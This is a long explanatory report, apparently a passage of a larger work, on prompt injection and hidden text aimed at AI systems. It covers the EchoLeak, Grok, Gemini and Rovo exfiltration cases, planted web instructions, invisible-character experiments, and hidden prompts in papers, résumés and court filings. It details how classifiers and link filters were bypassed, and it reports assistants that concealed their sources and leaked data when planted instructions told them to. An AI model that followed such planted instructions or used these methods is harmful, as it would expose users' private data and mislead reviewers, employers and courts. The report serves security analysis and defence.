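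Microsoft's report illustrates the danger with invented cases. In one, a finance director spends millions on a supplier because an assistant's memory contains a planted recommendation. In another, an assistant draws all its news from one outlet because it was instructed to treat that outlet as the most reliable. These outcomes are plausible if an assistant follows the saved instruction, but Microsoft doesn't report that any of them has happened. The prompts it found promoted businesses, and it gives no example from a political campaign.

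Hidden text on a web page might influence an AI assistant without the user clicking anything. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketing, website owners were already hiding white text on white pages 25 years ago to improve their search rankings. Search engines used that text to rank pages, the publication notes, but a language model may use it to draw conclusions about a page's subject. Liu and Ming got false answers from commercial AI services with manipulated PDF files, but they gave the services the files directly. In AI search, the system would first have to include the page with hidden text among the few it selects, and their experiment did not test that step.

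### How much these attacks could distort public debate

Boucher and colleagues warn that their search attack could support disinformation campaigns. Its reach depends on how many people copy the altered name instead of typing it. If a post reaches 100,000 people, 2% of them look up the drug, and a quarter of those copy its name, 500 people would see Eve's results. These percentages are only illustrative, since the researchers did not measure how often people copy search terms. They note that some social media users would search by clicking on a term, which also preserves the alteration.

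The post would spread its false claim to all 100,000 people even without special characters. Eve could also include a link to one of her sites, which would be easier than getting several of them into a search index. The altered name adds apparent confirmation, because Alice has done her own search and found several websites that seem independent of the post. The alteration therefore affects only the few people who try to check the claim, some of whom might otherwise have warned others that it was false.

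An attacker can often get a similar result by inventing a new name. *Fact-Saboteurs* mentions that attackers may try to fill a "data void", a subject with little reliable information so far. If Eve invents a brand name for the drug, only her sites will mention it, and they will come up even for people who type the name. An altered spelling is more useful when the drug already has a well-known name and accurate pages about it, because it keeps readers from finding those pages.

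Openly published falsehoods also have a much longer record. *Fact-Saboteurs* cites an organized campaign that promoted far-right positions on the Croatian edition of Wikipedia for almost a decade, and an edit that changed an article's description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Neither involved invisible characters. By contrast, Boucher and colleagues demonstrated their search attack only in experiments and report no real campaign that used it.

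The summary buttons take one click, and a single saved instruction could affect many later answers. They also expose the company behind them, because the instruction has to name the source the assistant should favour. A business that regards the practice as advertising may not mind much. Exposure would be a drawback for a covert political campaign, but the campaign could avoid it by promoting a website with no visible connection to itself.

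Hiding a document from search requires no action by the reader. Boucher and colleagues suggest that someone could alter the text of a court disclosure or a patent so that it is public but hard to find. A company that must publish an embarrassing document could comply and still keep it from people who search for the relevant words. In the 2023 tests, five of the seven types of change hid at least 96% of the indexed pages on Google. A journalist who already had a link could still read the document normally, but would have no sign that other people could not find it.

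## Hidden instructions and the theft of data

A spam filter that misreads an email lets one bad message through. An AI assistant can do more damage, because it often has access to its user's mailbox, files and calendar, and may be able to send messages or open web pages. An attacker who gets instructions into the text the assistant processes may be able to obtain private data or make the assistant act on the attacker's behalf.

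### Why a stranger's text can work as a command

Nothing in a language model's input reliably separates the commands of its developer and user from the text of a document. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Developers can check that each entry in a form has the expected format. Emails and reports have no such format, and they often contain ordinary requests, such as "Please send me the figures by Friday", which are also instructions.

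Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. This lets the model answer questions about documents that weren't in its training data. If the program searches the user's mailbox, anyone who can email the user can add text to that input, even without an account with the assistant.

The possible harm depends on what the assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarize pages, but consider an assistant a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or process payments.

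### From an email to a leak

Suppose an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for an AI assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The employee may never open it. A week later she asks her assistant about a project, and its search program retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential project files. The model then follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information and add it to the end of a web address.

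The address belongs to a server that the attacker controls. Web addresses can carry data, as when the address of a search page includes the words someone searched for. If the employee's browser opens the address, the server records the request, and the attacker reads the stolen information in its log. The server doesn't have to send anything back.

This kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant without private data has nothing to leak, and one that processes only its user's writing never receives an outsider's instructions. An attacker may still distort the answers of an assistant that can't send information out, but can't collect the data.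 Many assistants meet all three conditions because each one makes them more useful. Willison wrote that people had already found leaks of this type in a dozen products.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the article Willison was commenting on, gives the fullest account. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history. Although only employees could use Copilot, anyone could add text to the mailbox it searched by sending an email.

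Copilot first had to retrieve the attacker's email. Search programs of this kind often convert the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then retrieve the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would come up only for questions about that subject, so Ravia's team wrote a long email with sections on training new staff, personnel rules, leave and other office matters, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

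The team had also considered altering the spelling. It added random characters to a text and replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, then compared the altered text with the original using one of OpenAI's models for turning text into lists of numbers. The similarity fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than that when compared with each other. An attacker could use such changes to make copies of one passage match many different questions, as long as the language model could still interpret the copies. But the team didn't know which model Copilot's search used, so it chose the simpler method.

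Microsoft had a classifier to block emails that contained instructions for Copilot. Ravia's team got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee and leaving out any mention of AI. They used no invisible characters or white text. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently difficult to detect because they could easily be ordinary instructions to the recipient.

The team then had to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but only if they were in the most common format. When the team used another standard format, which puts the address on a separate line, Copilot left the link in place. The employee would still have had to click it, so the team used an image instead, because browsers load images automatically.

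Microsoft had also limited which websites the page could load images from. One approved address belonged to a service of Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and the service would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data. Ravia's team had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

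The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. The attack could reveal anything in the model's input at that point, including the conversation so far and the files Copilot had fetched.

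Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft told the researchers that the vulnerability had affected no customers.

EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, but nobody is known to have stolen data with it. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in commercial service. Willison had also seen similar leaks before. Ravia claims more narrowly that it was the first zero-click vulnerability of this kind in a major AI application.

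### Grok, Gemini and Rovo

The most serious case of 2026 is probably a leak from Grok, xAI's assistant. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), published on 20 August, reports that the attack exposed users' full chat histories without users clicking anything. People discuss their health, money and families with chatbots, so a chat history can be more revealing than an email inbox.

Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, put encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key to decrypt them. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions in its sandbox, a closed environment where it can run code, and followed them. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, the instructions were to construct what was supposedly another decryption key. This "key" consisted of the user's personal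 data, and Grok sent it to an address the attacker controlled.

The researchers think the attack gets past safety filters because the filters usually scan text as it arrives, without decrypting it. The attacker's instructions looked like normal office correspondence in EchoLeak, but on the page for Grok they looked like a meaningless string until the assistant made them readable.

Utevsky's attack was also a demonstration, and SC Media mentions no thefts by criminals. The case is more worrying than EchoLeak because xAI had known about the vulnerability since June, yet Grok was still leaking data when news of it appeared in August. SC Media adds that, in the same week, a similar attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

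An earlier attack in 2026 used a calendar invitation. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security put instructions for Google's assistant Gemini in an event's description and sent the invitation to a user. When the user asked whether she had any meetings on a certain day, Gemini summarized all her meetings for that day, saved the summary in a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could read the new event. Google has since fixed the problem.

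That attack did not send data out through a web link, so removing links from Gemini's answers would not have stopped it. Any function that saves or sends text where an outsider can read it can meet the third condition for theft. A company may also overlook such a function when restricting an assistant. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes another zero-click demonstration against Rovo, an assistant from the workplace software company Atlassian. The attack bypassed the controls that organizations can set on Rovo's web searches, and task records and internal documents appeared in the attacker's server log.

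### Instructions planted by real attackers

People are also planting instructions for AI systems on the open web. In April, Help Net Security described two studies, one by Google and one by Forcepoint. Google's researchers scanned an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, focusing on blogs, forums and comment sections. They found many harmless instructions, such as one telling AI systems to "tweet like a bird". Others were meant to attract visitors to a website, steal passwords for software services or delete the files on a user's computer.

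Google reported a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how common these instructions are. The study did not cover social media pages.

Forcepoint found instructions for financial fraud. One page contained all the details of a PayPal transaction, with steps for an AI agent that could make payments. Another had instructions to send payments to a donation link. A third set of instructions appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems would follow them. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought the same wording on several websites suggested organized tools.

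Payment fraud has continued since then. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. Phishers have also begun to design emails to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. On 7 October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails of this kind that Barracuda had found.

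These findings show that attackers think the method is worth trying, but not how many assistants have followed planted instructions or how much money or data anyone has lost.

### Instructions in invisible characters

In most of these cases the instructions were ordinary words, but instructions written by ASCII smuggling stay invisible even if a person selects the text or changes its colour. Graves mentions a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger combined prompt injection with tag characters to get personal information out of Microsoft Copilot. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed with four older open models that invisible characters can also undermine the safety training that makes models refuse harmful requests.

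In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models follow instructions written this way, which software can read but people cannot. The title refers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to answer with a specific wrong word. A model counted as complying if its output contained that word and not the correct answer. In half the tests with hidden instructions, one tag character encoded each letter. In the other half, two kinds of zero-width character represented binary 0 and 1, and each letter took eight of them. A 12-character instruction therefore added 96 invisible characters to the question.

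Graves also varied how much help the models received. In some tests, they had no hint that the text contained anything unusual. In others, the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model) mentioned the hidden characters or explained exactly how to decode them. A final version combined the full explanation with a more aggressive hidden command to ignore all previous instructions. He ran every version with and without a tool that let the model run Python code.

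He tested two models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, which produced 8,308 outputs in all. The table gives the share of hidden instructions that each model followed, averaged over all levels of help.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

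The tool made a large difference because a model could write a short program to turn the invisible characters back into letters. Many assistants now have such a tool for calculations and data analysis, which also makes them more vulnerable to hidden instructions.

But the models rarely decoded the characters without a hint. With neither the tool nor a hint, no model followed more than 1.1% of the instructions. With the tool alone, models followed between 0% and 11%. Only the most susceptible models followed 98% to 100%, and only when they had both the tool and a hint.

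An attacker who controls only an email or a web page can't change the system prompt, so the best estimate of his chance of success is 0% to 11%. Graves says the higher rates measure what the models can decode. Those rates could matter where an attacker also supplies part of the prompt, for instance through the description of a plug-in. An attacker could write the decoding rules on the web page itself, but then he would have to hide them too. If he can hide them with white text, he can hide the instruction the same way and has little reason to encode it.

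The companies' models also responded to different characters. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters and between 48% and 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers handle the characters differently, but he didn't examine them. He concludes that Anthropic's models follow instructions in tag characters more often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't. Averaged over tests with and without the tool, it followed 27.5% of the zero-width instructions and 22.5% of those in tag characters. An attacker who didn't know which model he faced could include both kinds of character.

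The aggressive wording seemed to backfire with some models. Claude Opus 4 followed 32.0% of the ordinary instructions and 23.9% of the aggressive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed 43.7% and 59.6%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the aggressive instructions always came with full decoding rules, while the average for the ordinary ones appears to include tests with partial hints or none. The extra help could explain the whole increase for Sonnet, and the drop for Opus probably understates how well that model resists openly hostile commands.

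A model that agrees to give a wrong answer to a trivia question, which is harmless, might still refuse to send out private files. Graves also didn't test a visible version of the instructions, so his results don't show how much making them invisible weakens an attack. He cites an earlier benchmark that used instructions in ordinary words, in which agents based on GPT-4 were vulnerable 24% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models have replaced most of those Graves tested, so neither result is a reliable guide to the assistants people use today.

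Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send many emails. If one injection attempt in a hundred works, an attacker who reaches 5,000 assistants can expect about 50 successes. The EchoLeak and Grok demonstrations show that a theft was possible, but they don't provide a comparable success rate.

### A page that assistants judged safe

When people and software read different things on the same page, the difference can also hide a danger from the assistant. In December 2025, the browser-security company LayerX built a web page that looked like a fan site for the video game *BioShock* and invited visitors to find a hidden surprise by typing a command on their computers. The command would have given an attacker remote control of those computers.

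Visitors could read this invitation, but the page's code contained it only as meaningless characters, which a custom font displayed as readable English. The code also contained harmless stories about the game, which the page displayed in letters one pixel high and the same colour as the background. An assistant that read the code without rendering the page would therefore find the stories and apparent gibberish.

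LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. All of them missed the danger, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps. More specific questions meant to help them detect the trick also failed. None of these assistants rendered the whole page as a browser does, so the result doesn't apply to AI agents that work from an image of the screen.

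LayerX describes the technique as a form of prompt injection, but the harmless stories contained no instructions for the assistants. The assistants correctly described the text they received but answered wrongly about the page the user saw. The technique is closer to the mismatched PDF fonts that Liu and Ming studied.

LayerX reported the problem to seven companies, whose replies it published.

| Company or product | Response | Reason given |
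|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem | None needed |
| Google | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 | The attack relied too much on social engineering, and Google saw no significant harm to users |
| OpenAI | Rejected it | The report lacked the required impact and fell outside the rules of its reporting programme |
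| Anthropic | Rejected it | Its rules exclude social engineering and problems with the content of a model's responses |
| Perplexity | Rejected it | This was a known limitation of language models, and the user would have to run the command himself |
| Dia | Rejected it | Its rules cover injections only if they steal data or take unauthorized actions |
| xAI | Rejected it | Problems with its models belong in a separate reporting channel |

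Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) called these responses disappointing. The companies are right that the attack takes no data by itself and that the victim has to type the command. Perplexity compared this to following bad advice on any website, but the user in LayerX's test was suspicious and asked the assistant for a second opinion. A wrong assurance at that point may persuade someone to run the command who would otherwise have stopped.

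LayerX suggested that Google closed the report because a fix would have taken too much effort, but offered no evidence for this. Its recommendations include comparing the page's code with the rendered page. A simpler recommendation is that an assistant that can't make this comparison should avoid saying that a page is safe.

### What concealment adds

EchoLeak and the calendar attack used plain sentences that the victim could have read. They worked without her opening the email or the invitation, because the assistant retrieved the text for her. An attacker often does not need invisible text when software collects the material.

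Hiding the instructions matters more when a person is likely to look at a document before an assistant processes it. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a demonstration by the researcher Michael Bargury, who shared a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. It contained 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in white, size-one type. Most readers would have noticed 300 visible words addressed to a chatbot, and some might have warned their colleagues. Payment instructions on a public website can also stay there longer if visitors don't see them.

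An attacker may also need to get past a filter, and invisible text doesn't necessarily help. A program can easily find tag characters, as Microsoft's did, but the EchoLeak email contained nothing so unusual. To catch it, a filter would have to detect that a request addressed to an employee was meant for her AI assistant, and a stricter filter would also block many genuine requests.

The method of hiding text also affects an attack's chance of success. White text often reaches the model as ordinary words. The model usually has to decode invisible characters first, and in Graves's tests the models seldom did so without help. An attacker who wants to steal data therefore has little reason to prefer ASCII smuggling unless he expects someone to inspect the text closely, such as by selecting the whole page or changing its background.

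## Hidden text aimed at peer review, hiring and courts

Scientific journals, employers and courts all have people read documents and make decisions that affect the writers. If a reader gives a document to a language model, the writer can include instructions for the model in text the reader won't notice. Researchers, job applicants and people involved in lawsuits have all tried this. Most used white or tiny letters in a PDF, which anyone can find by selecting all the text on the page.

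### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to review a paper before accepting it. These reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, and many now use AI. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes a December 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers. More than half used AI when judging papers, and 59% of those used it to write their reports, often against the rules.

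In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before publication. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. He sorted the prompts into four kinds. Ten were instructions for the model to write a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance because of the paper's supposed rigour and novelty, and two combined both. The last three outlined the entire review, with four strengths to praise and a list of minor weaknesses that the authors could easily fix.

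Many of the prompts had identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. The idea may have come from a November 2024 social media post. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers* reports that Jonathan Lorraine, a scientist at the chip company Nvidia, suggested hiding "some extra guidance" for AI reviewers that gave harsh reviews.

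Lin's count of eighteen is a minimum because he could find only prompts that authors had left in public versions of their papers. An author can add a prompt for the reviewers and delete it before publication. Lin found no prompts in published articles or on four other preprint sites.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, searched a preprint for the word "ignore". He found an instruction inside a graph, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain the instruction.

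On 19 November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. The hidden prompt was in the article's data availability statement. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the researchers confirmed that they had put the prompt in the revised manuscript. They therefore added it while the journal was still considering the paper, as Lin had suspected some authors would.

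### Whether the prompts change a review

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments with papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They chose papers published before November 2022, when powerful chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These percentages don't measure how often a rejection became an acceptance, but the researchers report that hidden text could reliably steer the recommendation too. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

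How much a hidden prompt helps an author depends heavily on how strict the reviewing model already is. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without a prompt. In *Invisible Text Injection*, a study of medical peer review, the models accepted none of the papers at first and at least 99.2% after the researchers added hidden text.

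The effect of hidden text also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin told a chatbot to write a negative review, hidden prompts had no effect. In the medical study, when the researchers told the models to reject the papers, hidden text no longer raised the scores significantly, but it still made the models overlook more flaws. Across the whole study, detection fell most sharply in Google's model, which caught a flaw in the results section 88.9% of the time without hidden text and 47.8% with it. A reviewer who asks a model only for criticism may therefore get a harsh review that omits the most serious error.

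### The authors' defence

Some authors admitted that the prompts were wrong. A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said one paper's authors would withdraw it. But The Decoder reports that Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI themselves. On this view, a hidden prompt exposes reviewers who break the rules by giving the paper to a chatbot, while those who read the paper themselves never notice it.

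Lin replies that a real trap wouldn't benefit the person who set it. An author could, for example, have told the model to review a different paper, which would have exposed the reviewer without improving the submission's chances. All 18 papers instead contained hidden requests for praise. Praise also makes a poor trap, because an author who receives an enthusiastic review can't tell whether it came from a chatbot or from a person who liked the paper.

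Lin classifies hidden prompts as a questionable research practice, a category of misconduct less serious than fabricating data or plagiarizing. He chose this category partly because it doesn't require proof of intent. Some authors may have planned to deceive, while others may have copied a fashionable trick without thinking.

### Traps set by the organizers

Conference organizers have since built the kind of trap Lin described. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers for its 2026 meeting state whether they would accept a ban on language models. It applied the ban to some reviewers and allowed the rest limited help from the models. No reviewer who strongly preferred the policy of limited help had to follow the ban.

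*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers checked for violations. They compiled 170,000 phrases, chose two at random for each paper and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a person would almost never write both by accident. The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which also developed statistical tests to limit false accusations across a large number of reviews. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

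ICML found that 506 reviewers had written 795 reviews that broke its strict policy on language model use. It deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Authors who submit a paper usually have to provide a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for this reason. ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers presumably had co-authors who had broken no rule.

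The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, so the share among reviewers who had promised not to use a model must have been higher. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. However, the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless reviewers.

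NeurIPS also hid prompts in papers in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews, and this confused some honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found a hidden prompt when he converted a paper to a Word document before reviewing it. He marked the paper for rejection because he assumed its authors had written the prompt, then changed his mind when he found a prompt in a second paper. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the authors, but a reviewer who didn't ask might have rejected a paper over a prompt its authors hadn't written.

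Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. Shah speaks as an organizer, and the critics quoted by The Transmitter are reviewers who noticed the prompts, so neither account is a survey of opinion.

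### The rules on AI in peer review

Publishers disagree on whether reviewers may use AI. Lin reports that in July 2025 Elsevier and Cell Press banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% explicitly banned it, 32% allowed some use and 22% gave no guidance. The organizers of ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output.

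There is more agreement about authors who hide prompts. Taylor & Francis's retraction notice for the biomechanics article cited only the prompt, which the publisher treated as a breach of its editorial policies. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may reject the papers of people who break its rules, and it keeps a list of their names that it may share with other conferences and journals on request.

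Some organizers have made AI reviews official. For its 2026 round, the AAAI conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) claim that AI reviews are now better than excellent human ones on every measure they could construct. They also cite two recent comparisons, one favouring AI reviewers and the other favouring human reviewers. If journals rely more on AI reviews, authors will have more reason to write for the model, and they will no longer be able to say they only meant to expose forbidden AI use.

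### Hidden keywords in résumés

Employers openly use software to sort job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the records of hireEZ, a recruiting software company. They found hidden text meant to influence the screening in 2,030, about 1%.

Their detector worked in two stages. A program first searched each PDF for letters smaller than four points, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and passages that left almost no visible marks on the rendered page. It flagged text in roughly 2% of the résumés and sent it to the language model GPT-5, which classified it as deliberate manipulation or an accident. The team also built a second detector, in which a model compared an image of each page with the extracted text to find words that appeared only in the text. The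 second detector produced fewer false positives but took 18 times as long and cost 134 times as much, so the team used the first for its count.

Manual checks suggested that 86.1% of the first detector's findings were correct. The false positives included decorative lettering and remnants of watermarks. If the same rate applied to all 2,030 flagged résumés, about 1,750 contained hidden text, or 0.9% of all the résumés. Zhang and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but even if 2% of such résumés contained it, a sample of that size would have about a 13% chance of including none. The true figure could therefore be well above 1%.

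In more than 90% of the manipulated résumés, the hidden text listed skills, described jobs or repeated the advertisement's requirements, and contained no instructions. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably more effective than a command. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A hidden skill fits one of those fields, but a command such as "Hire Me" fits none and may be discarded.

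This also explains why general-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly. The team tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two found at most seven of these. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one, so a detector has to check whether a person could see it.

Applicants were hiding keywords in résumés before employers used language models. In the older of the two collections, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, perhaps because news coverage had made prompt injection better known. In the second half of 2025 it fell to 0.67%, back within its earlier range, although the paper's summary describes a noticeable increase in the practice over the past one to two years. In the newer collection, the estimated number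 of manipulated résumés kept growing, but their share declined because more people were applying.

The study doesn't show whether the hidden text got anyone a job, because the records did not include hiring decisions and the team chose not to attack screening systems in use. *ResumeShield* (2026), which proposes a defence, summarizes controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were about equally good and few cheated. The advantage collapsed once many did. For example, five extra points would move one of 100 similar applicants to the top of the list, but wouldn't change the order if all 100 received them.

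### A court filing in Connecticut

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court with hidden text at the beginning and end, in white type no more than about a third of the normal size. The text was an instruction for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it, according to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026).

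According to Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the hidden text after he noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott then hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a scene from *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring his documents to the court on paper. The lawsuit can continue. Bush and Gray believe Spader's decision was the first in America to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

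The hidden text had no effect, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, but he still punished the attempt. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, he compared the text to a private communication with a judge, which courts forbid because the other side can't hear it or answer. He also pointed out that the opposing lawyers might use AI even if the court did not. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor showed that such tools can be vulnerable by hiding text in a document that made Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers, display a fake login page. Vincent's maker has since fixed the flaw.

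Elliott told Koebler that he was auditing the court. If the court used no AI, he argued, nobody would ever find the instruction, and if it did, he would have shown that AI had processed the document. The first claim was wrong, because the judge had found the text without AI. The second has the same weakness as the authors' defence of their hidden prompts. Elliott asked the model to support his motion, when an audit could have asked it to insert a harmless word.

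The instruction may not have worked on a current model. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that when Koebler's publication gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a ruling, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about the hidden text, it replied that it had noticed and ignored the instructions, and that they cast doubt on the filer's good faith. This was a single informal test, and a model's explanation of its own answer is not always reliable.

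A Brazilian court had dealt with a similar case in May. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes how two lawyers hid an instruction for the court's AI system to treat their filing lightly and not question the attached documents. Brazilian labour courts use a system called Galileu, whose screening caught the instruction before it reached the model. The court fined the lawyers about 16,000 US dollars, a tenth of the disputed sum, and reported them to the bar.

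### Who gains and who loses

Conferences accept a limited number of papers and employers interview only a few applicants, so hidden text that moves one person up may take a place from someone who hid nothing. That person usually never finds out, because the rejection letter won't give the reason. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the opponent is identifiable and can at least inspect the document and complain.

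Hidden text can help its author only if the person responsible relies on the software's output without reading the document closely. According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, Spader used AI-assisted tools while preparing his decision, but he checked their output and took responsibility for the result. A recruiter with thousands of applications can't print and read them all, so employers depend much more on software that compares the visible page with the extracted text.

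### Who is at fault

James Heathers, who investigates research misconduct, blames authors who hide AI commands in their papers. He told *Nature* that they turn other people's dishonesty into a weapon for their own advantage, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. ICML's ethics statement, which Nair quotes in an article for the publishing-services company Enago, compares the practice to bribery, since an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

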